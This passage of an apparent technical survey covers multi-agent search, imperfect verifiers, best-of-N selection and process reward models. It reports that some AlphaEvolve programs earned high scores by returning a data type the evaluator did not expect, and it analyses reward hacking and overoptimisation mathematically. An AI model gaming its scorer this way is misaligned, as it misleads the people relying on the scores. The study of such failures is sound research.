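| Packing shapes, Opus 4.6, 72 hours (share of area filled) | 0.893 | 0.922 |
| Smallest digit classifier, GPT-5.6 Sol, 96 hours | 3,160 bytes | 1,957 bytes |

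ARC-AGI-3 is a set of grid games without instructions, in which a player has to work out the rules and clear six to ten levels. GPT-6 Astra now does well on it, so the researchers used a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to leave room for improvement. Three communicating agents solved as many games as 13 independent ones, and five solved as many as 33. The teams used nearly twice as many output tokens as the same number of independent agents, but the groups of 13 and 33 used 3.8 and 4.9 times as many as the teams they matched.

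These multipliers are less certain than they look. The team of five solved only four of the 25 games. On two of those four, the reported rates imply that exactly one of the 64 independent trials succeeded. One more success on each would have reduced the number of independent agents needed to match the team from 33 to about 21. The evidence that communication helped at all is stronger. On one game, none of the 64 independent trials succeeded, while teams of five won 65% of the time. A single agent with five times the usual budget did not win that game either.

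In the packing task, agents wrote a program to fit irregular shapes into the smallest possible rectangle. The three-hour comparison used equal total agent time, with 60 runs by single agents and 20 by teams of three. According to the best team's logs, one agent proposed placing each piece where it would touch as many others as possible, but its program was slow and barely changed the score. A second agent reimplemented the idea from the written description and made it fast enough to test every orientation of a piece. A third also counted contact with the rectangle's sides.

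The digit classifier had to recognise handwritten digits with at least 99.4% accuracy in as few bytes as possible. The team's version was 2,461 bytes, about 20% smaller than the best human one. One agent's design had fallen behind the team's best, but combining it with another agent's final layer produced a new record. There was only one team run, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

A simple model explains why sharing can save time. Let $X_{ij}$ be the time agent $i$ needs to find improvement $j$, with $m$ improvements in all. The fastest independent agent and the team finish after

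$$T_{\text{best}}=\min_i\sum_{j=1}^{m}X_{ij},\qquad T_{\text{team}}=\sum_{j=1}^{m}\min_i X_{ij}.$$

Suppose one agent needs one hour for the first improvement and five for the second, while another needs four hours for the first and two for the second. Alone, each takes six hours. If they share each improvement as soon as either finds it, they finish in three. With only one improvement to find, the two formulas are identical, so sharing saves no time.

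Independent agents did better when the budget was small. They led on ARC-AGI-3 up to about 400,000 output tokens per agent, and on the classifier task for roughly the first hour. Five agents splitting one agent's normal budget did worse than a single agent with all of it.

Independent agents also did slightly better on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks that are officially graded only at the end. At least one of two independent attempts succeeded on 62.36% of tasks, compared with 60.67% for teams of two, but there were only two team runs per task. The comparison also favours the independent agents, because they succeed if either of their two results passes, while a team submits only one.

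### A machine-checked proof from a long run

In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. The result means that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random inputs with exponentially fewer reads of the input than an ordinary computer needs. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), its research system ran copies of a non-public Anthropic model and completed a proof on the third day. The system then improved the result twice while working on related problems. Lean accepted both the first proof and the final version.

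Lean certified the finished proof, but that does not show that its results on earlier attempts guided the search. Scott Aaronson, who posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) that he did not know how much PSI's software contributed compared with the model. The proof shows what a long AI run can achieve when a checker can confirm the result, but it is not evidence for any particular search method.

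### What limits the search

One limit is the time it takes to score an attempt. FunSearch typically used 15 processes to generate programs and 150 to evaluate them. In TTT-Discover's mathematical tasks, 25,600 attempts would take more than 4,200 hours of machine time if each used the full ten minutes. With 512 machines, the run would still take over eight hours, and more machines would not shorten it because each of the 50 rounds builds on the previous one.

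Search can also lose diversity. If every attempt starts from the current best solution, the candidates become variations on one idea. In the model of communicating agents, five agents that follow only two distinct approaches are no faster than two agents. FunSearch keeps its islands separate for this reason, and periodically replaces the programs in the worst half of the islands with copies of good programs from the other half. AlphaEvolve can also use MAP-Elites, which keeps the best program of each kind, such as the best short program and the best long one.

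A long record of attempts can also narrow the search. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Zaharia, 2026) found that agents made fewer and smaller changes as their records grew, whether they worked alone, in parallel or in communication with each other. Periodically deleting everything except the best candidate and restarting from it improved results by up to 15% over parallel agents and up to 39% over a single agent. Restarting frees the agents from their earlier plans, even though keeping only one candidate may seem to reduce diversity further.

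Another problem is that a score may not measure the real goal. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes AlphaEvolve programs that got a high score by returning a type of data the evaluator did not expect. A score can also mislead without such an exploit. TTT-Discover improved a method for removing noise from measurements of gene activity, partly by optimising the benchmark's own metric, but Eric Sun, a biologist who reviewed the result, warned that a better score might not lead to new biological insights.

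Some tasks offer no reliable measure of progress. One Terminal-Bench task asks for the largest eigenvalue of a matrix. The agents can check that they have found an eigenvalue, but not that it is the largest. They could write better checks, but any mistakes in those checks would misdirect the search.

### Do very large groups of agents help?

Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that additional agents mainly help solve problems sooner, and that their benefit on harder problems shrinks quickly and may disappear. He therefore doubts that even millions of copies of today's models would make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems, though he acknowledges that experimental data is limited.

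A simulation in *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) illustrates two reasons for diminishing returns. It represents a project as about 723 steps in 17 layers, with a structure fitted to two real searches for better ways to train AI models. Early on, about five in six new variants improve on the one they came from, but in the deepest layer only about one in three does. Later steps also take longer and must wait for earlier ones, so a chain from the first layer to the last takes about 94 times as long as the first step, however many agents are available. Because the decline in improvements is an assumption, the simulation shows how returns could diminish but not how fast they do in practice.

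One reply is that many groups of agents waste much of their effort. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (Mirhoseini, 2026) reports that agents often wait for one another or repeat work. Giving them a shared task queue and immediate access to one another's findings raised accuracy on long software tasks by up to 17.5 percentage points over the strongest alternative. The ARC-AGI-3 results also suggest that more agents add more than speed, since teams won a game that no independent agent had won in 64 tries. But those teams had at most five members, and Park and colleagues note that returns may diminish beyond that.

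The most striking example of a much larger group is OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with about 10,000 agents running at once. It is evidence against the claim that large groups are useful only for easier problems. It doesn't show how much the group's size mattered, which would require comparable runs with 10, 100 or 1,000 agents.

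## Why can more samples make an imperfect scorer choose worse answers?

Each extra sample may be correct, but it may also be a wrong answer that the scorer rates highly. An exact checker rejects every wrong answer, so accuracy equals coverage. With a weaker scorer, accuracy levels off below coverage and sometimes falls as N grows.

### Scorers that accept or reject

A test suite either accepts a program or rejects it. Suppose it accepts a correct program with probability $\tau$ (the true-positive rate) and a wrong one with probability $f$ (the false-positive rate), and each sampled program is correct with probability $p$. A sample is then both correct and accepted with probability $a=\tau p$. The test suite accepts a sample, correct or not, with probability $s=\tau p+f(1-p)$.

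Suppose the system returns the first answer that passes, and fails if none of the N answers does. It succeeds on the $k$th attempt if the first $k-1$ answers fail the tests and the $k$th is correct and passes. Adding up these chances gives the accuracy after N samples:

$$S_N=\sum_{k=1}^{N}(1-s)^{k-1}a=\frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right).$$

Iyengar proves that picking at random among all accepted answers gives the same accuracy, since this amounts to shuffling the answers and taking the first that passes.

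The bracketed term is the chance that at least one answer passes, which approaches 1 as N grows. The fraction $a/s$ is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and it does not depend on N. Accuracy rises towards this fraction, called the precision ceiling, but cannot exceed it. The table shows the result for a scorer with a true-positive rate of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.1.

| Samples | Coverage, $p=0.2$ | Accuracy, $p=0.2$ | Coverage, $p=0.02$ | Accuracy, $p=0.02$ |
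|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 18% | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 89% | 66% | 18% | 11% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 69% | 87% | 16% |
| No limit | 100% | 69% | 100% | 16% |

The same scorer has a much lower ceiling on the harder problem because most of the answers it scores are wrong. Passing multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by $\tau/f$, here 9. This raises the odds from 1:4 to 9:4 on the easier problem, but only from 1:49 to 9:49 on the harder one. Drawing more samples does not raise the odds for a passing answer any further. For 90% of passing answers to be correct on the harder problem, the factor would have to be 441, which means a false-positive rate of about 0.2% instead of 10%.

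An experiment with few samples may not reveal the ceiling. Iyengar shows that, compared with a scorer that never accepts a wrong answer, false positives lower accuracy after N samples by at most N times the average false-positive rate. If one wrong answer in a thousand passes, the loss is at most one percentage point after ten samples but can be large after thousands.

### False positives in unit tests

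Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) warned of this limit early, in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They studied HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming exercises whose tests leave many cases unchecked, and concluded that no number of attempts by a weak model can match a single attempt by a sufficiently strong one.

Iyengar later measured how often wrong programs pass HumanEval's original tests, using a more thorough test suite to decide which programs were correct. The rate rose with the model's ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. A stronger model's mistakes are presumably subtler, so simple tests miss more of them.

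A strong model can have a higher ceiling than a weak one even if a larger share of its wrong programs pass the tests, because it writes fewer wrong programs. Suppose the tests accept every correct program. A model that is right 10% of the time, with 1.5% of its wrong programs passing, has a ceiling of 88%. One that is right 90% of the time, with 31% of its wrong programs passing, has a ceiling of 97%. The weaker model's ceiling is below the 90% that the stronger one achieves with a single attempt and no tests, as the conclusion of Stroebl and his co-authors implies.

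Under this model, more attempts never reduce the share of problems solved. They can still be harmful if a wrong answer is worse than no answer, for instance when a faulty program goes into use. Let a correct answer be worth 1, a wrong one cost $c$, and no answer count as zero. The expected value for one problem is

$$U_N=\frac{a-c(s-a)}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right).$$

The value rises with N when $a-c(s-a)$ is positive and falls when it is negative. It usually rises on easy problems, but it can fall on hard ones because most of the answers that pass are wrong. For example, consider the scorer from the table with $c=1$, where $p$ is 0.5 for half the problems and 0.02 for the other half. The average value is 0.16 after one attempt, peaks at 0.24 after three, and then drops towards 0.06. By the third attempt the system has answered most of the easy problems, so further attempts mainly add wrong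 answers to hard ones. Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern in their experiments, where the best number of attempts was often below ten.

### Graded scores and the contest at the top

With graded scores, more samples can reduce accuracy even if wrong answers carry no extra penalty. Suppose a judge marks answers out of ten, and 40% of answers get a 9, of which 90% are correct. Only 1% get a 10, and half of those are wrong because one kind of mistake happens to earn full marks. The top mark is usually a 9 in a pool of five answers but almost always a 10 in a pool of 500, so the accuracy of best-of-N falls towards 50% with the larger pool.

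Iyengar proves that this holds generally for scorers that use a fixed set of marks. As N grows, the accuracy of best-of-N approaches the share of correct answers among those with the highest mark the scorer ever gives. How reliably the scorer marks ordinary answers does not affect this limit.

For scores on a continuous scale, Yano and colleagues describe best-of-N as comparing the highest-scoring correct answer with the highest-scoring wrong one. The system succeeds if the correct answer scores higher. If each answer is correct with probability $p$, a pool of $N$ answers contains about $Np$ correct answers and $N(1-p)$ wrong ones.

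The effect of the second sample is easy to calculate. Let $q$ be the probability that a random correct answer scores higher than a random wrong one. With two samples, the system succeeds if both are correct, or if one is correct and has the higher score. Its accuracy therefore changes by

$$S_2-S_1=p^2+2p(1-p)q-p=p(1-p)(2q-1).$$

Accuracy rises if $q$ exceeds one half, which only requires the scorer to be right more often than not when it compares a correct answer with a wrong one. In the long run, however, the result depends on which group produces more extreme scores. Combining the two conditions gives four kinds of curve:

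| Correct answers usually score higher? | Highest scores in a very large pool | Accuracy as N grows |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Correct answers | Improves |
| No | Correct answers | Drops at first, then recovers |
| Yes | Wrong answers | Improves at first, then collapses |
| No | Wrong answers | Declines |

The third case is reward hacking. In a few trials with small pools, the scorer would appear to work well. But as the pool grows, accuracy eventually falls towards zero, even though the pool contains more and more correct answers.

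Normal distributions make it possible to estimate when this happens. Let the scores of correct answers have mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and those of wrong answers $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$. The highest of N draws from a normal distribution is roughly $\mu+\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$. The mean matters most when N is small, but the standard deviation matters more and more as N grows. If correct answers score higher on average while the scores of wrong answers vary more, the two maxima are equal at about

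$$N^*=e^{g^2/2},\qquad\text{where}\quad g=\frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}.$$

With means of 1 and 0 and $\sigma_c=1$, $N^*$ is about 7 if $\sigma_w$ is 1.5 and about 270,000 if $\sigma_w$ is 1.2. A modest difference in spread can therefore determine whether the problem appears after a few samples or only at a sample size too large to be practical.

The formula gives only a rough scale. It leaves out the success rate $p$, and it marks the point where the maxima meet rather than the N with the highest accuracy. It also assumes independent samples and normally distributed scores. The approximation for the maximum works best for large pools, and Yano and his co-authors found an average error of about 3–4% at N = 32. An $N^*$ of 7 therefore indicates little more than that the maxima meet after very few samples.

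Even when the chance of choosing a correct answer approaches 1 as the number of samples N grows, improvement is slow with an imperfect scorer. If scores are normally distributed and correct answers have the larger spread, the chance of failing on a single problem falls only roughly as a power of N, not exponentially as with an exact checker. The exponent is $(\sigma_c/\sigma_w)^2-1$, which is 0.44 when $\sigma_c$ is 1.2 times $\sigma_w$. Ignoring factors that change more slowly, ten times as many samples then cut the chance of failure to a little over a third of its earlier value.

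### Evidence from real reward models

To test the theory, Yano and his colleagues used six reward models to score the 10,000 answers per problem from *Large Language Monkeys*, covering 2,878 combinations of a problem and an answering model. Correct answers had higher mean scores than wrong ones in all the settings the team tabulated, and the scores of wrong answers usually varied more. These averages match the conditions for reward hacking. For example, on grade-school problems answered by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the reward model RAMO gave correct answers a mean score of −2.8 with a variance of 0.49, and wrong answers a mean of −4.0 with a variance of 1.4. Both conditions held for about 71% of individual problems.

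Overall accuracy still rose with N. The table compares pools of 32 and 8,192 answers for four of the reward models, on all problems and on those where reward hacking occurred.

| Reward model | All problems, N = 32 | All problems, N = 8,192 | Hacked problems, N = 32 | Hacked problems, N = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen3-1.7B | 32.6% | 37.3% | 15.8% | 3.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen3-4B | 33.1% | 37.5% | 25.2% | 17.9% |
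| Skywork-Qwen3-8B | 33.5% | 39.5% | 15.7% | 4.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-RM-RB2 | 31.5% | 34.3% | 19.0% | 5.7% |

A decline is expected on problems selected for reward hacking. It is more informative that gains on other problems outweighed this decline for all four reward models. The gains were small, however, with 256 times as many samples adding between three and six percentage points.

There are two likely reasons why accuracy did not collapse on most problems. When the two spreads are similar, the turning point may lie far beyond 8,192 samples. The scores are also not always close to normally distributed. When RAMO scored the model Pythia-12B's answers to MATH problems, 47% of the score distributions for correct answers passed a goodness-of-fit test for normality, but only about 5% of those for wrong answers did. The theory explains how a collapse can happen, but the normal formula is not a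 reliable way to predict when. Accuracy can also fall across a whole benchmark, as it did in Yu and colleagues' experiment with grade-school mathematics, described earlier.

### Overoptimisation

Researchers had measured the same effect on general chatbot requests before reasoning models existed. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, needed far more quality ratings than people could provide, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement and called its scores the gold reward. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its preferences and used these smaller models to select answers. They then used the gold reward to check whether the selected answers had improved.

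Their formula uses a measure of how far best-of-N shifts the answers away from what the model normally writes, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For best-of-N it is $\ln N-(N-1)/N$. Writing $d$ for its square root, the average gold reward, counted from the level of a single random answer, is

$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d).$$

The numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. Quality peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to its starting level at $d=\alpha/\beta$. The decline is slow for best-of-N. If quality peaks at 100 samples, for example, the formula predicts that it returns to its starting level at about 5 million. The team chose the formula using data up to N = 1,000 and then checked it with up to 60,000 samples, which makes it more credible than a curve fitted after the fact.

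Larger reward models and more training data gave better results. When trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Making the answering model larger reduced the benefit of selection but barely moved the peak. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, updated this work with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and smaller reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. They derived a law that accounts for the amount of preference data, and it explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. Both studies use a model as the gold standard, so they show how one reward model diverges from another, which may differ from how it diverges from people's judgments.

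Ordinary noise in the scores does not explain the decline. Suppose the score equals true quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed. Selecting for a high score then also selects for lucky noise, and only a share

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

of the gain in score is a gain in quality. If the two variances are equal, the share is one half. It is never negative, so quality would grow more slowly than the score but would not fall. Gao and colleagues concluded that a decline requires a different kind of error. Yano's account supplies one possibility, since it allows scores to vary more among wrong answers than among correct ones. As Yano and colleagues summarise it, *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) explains overoptimisation as a trade-off between the gains from a larger N and the harm from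 reward-model errors.

### When asking more judges lowers precision

Language models often judge other models' answers. A judge can make random errors, or it can consistently accept a particular mistake as correct. Asking the judge again, or taking the majority verdict of several judges, corrects the random errors but not the consistent ones.

Iyengar analysed the verdicts of eight model judges on answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to 500 MATH problems. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. On average, a judge accepted 50.7% of the wrong answers. If each judge had that error rate and they erred independently, only about 15% of the wrong answers would have been accepted by six or more. The judges therefore share many of their mistakes.

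Whether more verdicts help depends on two rates. Let $T_k$ be the chance that a majority of $k$ verdicts accepts a correct answer, and $F_k$ the chance that it accepts a wrong one. The precision ceiling depends on their ratio, so asking $k$ times lowers it if

$$\frac{F_k}{F_1}>\frac{T_k}{T_1},$$

that is, if majority voting raises the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of correct ones.

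Iyengar gives an example in which 60% of the wrong answers are deceptive and have a 75% chance of passing each verdict, while the other 40% have a 5% chance. A single verdict accepts 47% of the wrong answers on average. A majority vote over very many verdicts accepts all the deceptive answers and rejects the others, so it accepts 60% of the wrong answers. If 90% of the correct answers always pass and 10% never do, repeated judging still accepts 90% of them. For a model that is right 40% of the time, the accuracy ceiling, which is the share of accepted answers that are correct, therefore falls from 56% to 50%.

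If only the correct answers change, so that each has a 60% chance of passing any one verdict, a majority vote over many verdicts accepts all of them. The ceiling then rises from 46% to 53%, even though the number of wrong answers accepted increases by as much as before. A higher false-positive rate alone therefore does not make repeated judging harmful.

The actual judges gave different results on two benchmarks. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions.

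| Change from one verdict to a majority of nine | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of wrong answers | Multiplied by 1.05 | Multiplied by 0.75 |
| Acceptance of correct answers | Multiplied by 1.03 | Multiplied by 1.07 |
| Average precision ceiling per problem | 71.7% to 71.8% | 56.9% to 63.8% |
| Accuracy | Between −0.3 and +0.1 points | +1.2 points at N = 4, +4.8 at N = 64 |

Nine verdicts lowered the ceiling on 61% of the MATH-500 problems, but the changes cancelled out on average, so the extra judging mostly wasted computation rather than doing harm. On GPQA, the judges' errors were more often random, and the benefit grew with the number of candidates. A developer can find out which case applies by having the judges assess a few hundred answers whose correctness is known.

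### Open-ended work

A legal memo or a product review has no answer key, so it is harder to select an answer and to measure the result. The clearest recent evidence comes from *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a report on a model that Thomson Reuters built from the open model Qwen3.5-397B. The report compares several families of test-time methods on open-ended tasks from different fields, giving each the same number of tokens.

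The best candidate in the pool improved steadily with more computation. The selected answers did not improve as much, because the reward models' scores correlated only weakly with true quality, and at every budget the choice was close to random. Choosing with a reward model recovered about 15% of what the team calls the headroom, the gap between an average answer and the best one in the pool. If an average answer scored 60 and the best scored 80, selection would return an answer scoring about 63.

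A method called Fusion, in which the model reads the candidates and writes a new answer from them, recovered about 40%, or 68 in the same example. With three candidates and one call to combine them, Fusion raised the finished Thomson model's scores by 1.4 to 8.8 points, with the smallest gain on a test of factual accuracy and the largest on a set of tax questions. Doubling the calls from four to eight brought no further gain on four of the five benchmark groups tested. Fusion recovered more than the reward models did, even though it needs no external reward.

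The same four-call method added 6.1 points on average to the original Qwen model but only 2.0 to Thomson, whose further training had already provided much of the gain available from extra sampling. Chen and colleagues note that a single answer from Thomson scored 71.9, slightly more than the 71.2 that Qwen reached with Fusion using about four times the compute.

The headroom figures may somewhat overstate how good the best answers in the pool are. If the grading is noisy, the highest grade among many candidates is partly due to luck, and no method could recover that part. But this noise affects the reward models and Fusion equally, so it does not explain why Fusion recovered more than twice as much.

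Zhang and He (2026), in *Test-Time Personalization*, show how weak correlation limits best-of-N. They asked a model to write headlines, paper titles, abstracts, reviews and posts in the style of particular users, with up to 30 candidates for each request. The quality of the selected text is approximately

$$U(N)\approx\mu+\rho\,\sigma\,c\sqrt{\ln N},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and spread of the candidates' quality, $\rho$ is the correlation between score and quality, and $c$ is a constant. A correlation of 0.2 gives one fifth of the gain that perfect selection would. Even perfect selection has diminishing returns, since going from 30 candidates to 900 increases the gain by only about 41%. If the correlation is negative, more candidates make the result worse from the start.

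An average correlation can hide this last case. For paper titles, a reward model trained on all users together correlated positively with quality overall, but negatively for 46% of the requests. Gains on some requests and losses on others nearly cancelled out, and the reward model did no better than picking at random. Training a separate model for each user improved the average correlation, but for a quarter of the users in the review task, these models gave almost the same score to every candidate, probably because they had too little data to learn from.

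### Testing the remedies

For a scorer that only accepts or rejects, stopping at the first accepted answer saves computation without losing accuracy. With graded scores, the system has to estimate when to stop. Yano and his colleagues do this without knowing which answers are correct. They fit two normal distributions to the scores seen so far, treat the one with the higher mean as the scores of correct answers, and compute $N^*$ from the fit. Sampling stops once the pool has at least 32 samples and has reached $N^*$, provided the distribution with the lower mean has the wider spread.

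With a planned budget of 8,192 samples, the rule saved between 21% and 32% of them for the four reward models in the table above. Overall accuracy stayed about the same for three models and rose by 0.7 points for the fourth. On the hacked problems, accuracy rose from 4.9% to 8.6% for the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model and from 5.7% to 11.6% for the Llama-based one, but both remained below their accuracies with only 32 samples, which were 15.7% and 19.0%. Across the four models, the rule recovered between 29% and 44% of the accuracy lost on these problems between 32 and 8,192 samples, so it usually stopped too late to be more than a partial defence against reward hacking.

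**Pessimistic selection** lowers each answer's score according to how uncertain that score is. If one answer scores 9 with an uncertainty of 3 and another scores 8 with an uncertainty of 0.5, subtracting the uncertainty favours the second. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026), as described by Yano and colleagues, finds that picking the highest score works when extreme scores are rare, but that a pessimistic correction is necessary when they are common.

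The correction depends on knowing where the scorer is unreliable. Zhang and He trained reward models to predict an uncertainty along with each score, which gave less weight to noisy examples during training. At 30 candidates, these models closed between 51% and 84% of the gap between random and perfect selection, depending on the task. Using the predicted uncertainty again during selection brought no further improvement. They measured quality by overlap in wording with what the user had written, and trained the reward models on the same measure. The result shows that a better-trained scorer can rescue best-of-N by this measure, but readers might judge the texts differently.

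Lowering a verifier's false-positive rate raises the precision ceiling. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) improves a model judge by using a finer scale, evaluating each candidate repeatedly and splitting the judgement into separate criteria. It reports better best-of-N selection on long tasks as a result. A finer scale can separate candidates that would otherwise tie. Repeated evaluation cannot correct a mistake that the judge makes every time.

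Making a verifier stricter is a simpler option, but it also rejects some correct answers. Iyengar tested a model that estimates whether a software repair is correct, using repairs that a 32-billion-parameter agent had proposed for 492 faults. With one attempt per fault, rejecting repairs with an estimate below 0.5 reduced the share of faults fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%, because there was no second attempt to replace a good repair that was rejected. A strict threshold helped only from about four attempts. With two to 16 attempts, the most Iyengar tested, returning the repair with the highest estimate beat every fixed threshold, so using graded scores is not always harmful with a moderate number of samples.

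A threshold also needs adjusting when the answering model changes. With a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models passed wrong MATH-500 answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model more often than wrong answers from an 8-billion-parameter one. The difference disappeared once Iyengar reset the threshold for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed. A pass-or-fail test suite has no threshold to adjust, so the only remedy is to write more tests.

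**Combining weak verifiers.** Several weak verifiers can, in principle, combine into a good one. If two scorers have the rates in the first table and make independent errors, returning only answers that both accept gives a true-positive rate of 0.81 and a false-positive rate of 0.01. Passing both then multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by 81, which raises the ceiling from 69% to 95% at $p=0.2$ and from 16% to 62% at $p=0.02$. If both scorers accept the same wrong answers, the second adds nothing. Real verifiers fall between these two cases, and the MATH-500 judges show how much their errors can overlap.

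Weaver, from *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025), combines many such verifiers into one score. In Iyengar's comparison, the answer with the highest Weaver score was right on 86% to 93% of MATH-500 problems with 4 to 64 candidates, compared with about 81% for the model judges. On GPQA, it was right on only about 43%, compared with 46% to 49% for a single verdict by one judge. Because the benefit of combining verifiers can vary this much between kinds of problems, the combined score needs to be tested on the problems it will be used for.

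## Does scoring each reasoning step beat scoring the finished answer?

A process reward model scores each reasoning step, so a search can abandon a solution that starts badly and use the computation on a better one. This isn't possible when only finished answers are scored. However, the search may also abandon solutions that start well. In the best-known comparison, searching step by step did better than best-of-N with few samples but worse with many.

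### How a process reward model learns to score steps

Suppose a jacket costs 60 dollars after a 25% discount, and a model has to find the original price, which is 80 dollars. One solution begins "60 dollars is 75% of the original price". Another begins "25% of 60 is 15", which is also true but usually leads to adding 15 to 60 and answering 75. A person labelling steps as true or false would accept both openings.

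Human labels are also expensive, especially for advanced mathematics. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced them with automatic labels. From each step of a solution, a model called the completer writes eight continuations, and a program compares their final answers with the known one. The step's soft label is the share of continuations that reach the correct answer. Its hard label is 1 if any continuation does and 0 otherwise. If three of the eight are correct, the soft label is 0.375 and the hard label is 1.

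Training then adjusts the predicted scores $r_i$ towards the labels $y_i$ by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_i\left[y_i\log r_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-r_i)\right].$$

With soft labels, the best possible prediction is the average label. The score therefore estimates the chance that the completer will reach the correct answer from this step, not the chance that the step is valid. These can differ because a strong completer may recover from a false step and a weak one may fail after a sound step. If a completer succeeds from a sound step 5% of the time, all eight continuations fail in 66% of cases, and the step gets a hard label of 0. This happens most on hard problems, where a search most needs good guidance. According to *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), Zhang and colleagues found bias in continuation-based labels in 2025 and proposed keeping only those that pass a consensus check.

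Labels can also come from the proof checker Lean. *LeanPRM* (2026) translates each step into a line of formal proof and labels the step by whether Lean accepts that line. In one example, a sound step was labeled faulty because its translation named a library result in a form that the installed version did not accept. Definitions of a faulty step also differ. LeanPRM marks the first unjustified step, but the benchmark ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the solution's validity.

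Labels can be even less certain outside mathematics. *PRO-Step* (2026) audited labels for a system that searches documents to answer questions. Agreement, measured on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer, 0.52 for searches and only 0.12 for intermediate reasoning. The last figure is imprecise because reasoning steps made up only a tenth of the audit.

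### Using step scores without a search

A developer can let the model finish every solution and use the step scores only to rank them. Wang and colleagues gave each solution the score of its lowest-scoring step. With 256 candidates per problem, they compared this method with a reward model that scored whole solutions.

| Answering model, on MATH500 | Majority voting | Reward model for whole solutions | Process reward model |
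|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-70B | 39.4% | 40.4% | 44.5% |
| LLemma-34B | 44.2% | 43.7% | 46.0% |
| DeepSeek-67B | 45.4% | 45.3% | 47.0% |

The process reward model led by 1.7 to 4.1 points here, but only by 0.7 to 1.4 points on the easier GSM8K, where solutions have fewer steps. Its training labels also took far more computation. The team labelled about 440,000 solutions. If each had five steps, sampling eight continuations per step would mean generating nearly 18 million continuations.

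This advantage may come more from training on step labels than from scoring steps when answering. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Parameters*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2025) got the best results by using only the last step's score, which amounts to scoring the whole answer. Their process reward model still beat an ordinary reward model, and the gap widened with more samples. They suggest that step labels mainly helped the scorer learn better internal representations. However, more step labels do not always produce a better scorer. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a scorer trained on both step and outcome labels slightly beat one trained on much more step data in best-of-N tests.

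### Beam search on the jacket problem

Beam search uses the scores while the model is still writing. In this example, it keeps two partial solutions, or beams, after each round, and the model writes two continuations of each. The scores are invented.

| Round | Candidate step | Score | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 dollars is 75% of the original price | 0.85 | Yes |
| 1 | 25% of 60 is 15 | 0.60 | Yes |
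| 1 | The original price minus 25 dollars is 60 | 0.20 | No |
| 1 | 75% of 60 is 45 | 0.10 | No |
| 2, after "75% of the original price" | Divide 60 by 0.75 | 0.90 | Yes |
| 2, after "75% of the original price" | Multiply 60 by 0.75 | 0.25 | No |
| 2, after "25% of 60 is 15" | Add 15 to 60 | 0.35 | Yes |
| 2, after "25% of 60 is 15" | Subtract 15 from 60 | 0.10 | No |

In round 3, the two continuations of the division give 80 and score 0.95 each, while the two continuations of the addition give 75 and score 0.30 each. The scores total 1.90 for the answer 80 and 0.60 for the answer 75, so the search returns 80.

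The model wrote twelve steps, as many as in four complete three-step solutions. Best-of-4 would have finished all four openings. Beam search dropped two of them and used the saved steps to explore the other two more thoroughly. But if the correct opening had scored 0.15, beam search would have dropped it in round 1 and could not have returned to it. Best-of-4 would have completed that solution, which could still have received a high score once finished.

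### Lookahead and Monte Carlo tree search

Lookahead search is meant to prevent such mistakes by having the model write $k$ more steps before scoring a candidate. After "25% of 60 is 15", the model will probably add 15 to 60 in the next step, so the candidate's score drops from 0.60 to 0.35. This improves the estimate, but the search takes about $k+1$ times as much compute.

Monte Carlo tree search keeps the whole tree and can return to a branch it had neglected. In each round, it follows the most promising branches down from the question, adds a new step, estimates its value and updates the averages along the path. A common rule chooses the branch $i$ with the highest

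$$\bar r_i+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{n_i}},$$

where $\bar r_i$ is the branch's average result, $n_i$ is the number of visits to it, $n$ is the number of visits to all the branches at that point, and $c$ controls how much the search explores. Suppose one branch averages 0.8 after 16 visits and another averages 0.6 after four. With $c=0.5$, their totals are 1.02 and 1.03, so the search visits the weaker branch. If that visit also yields 0.6, the totals become 1.02 and 0.99, and the search goes back to the stronger one.

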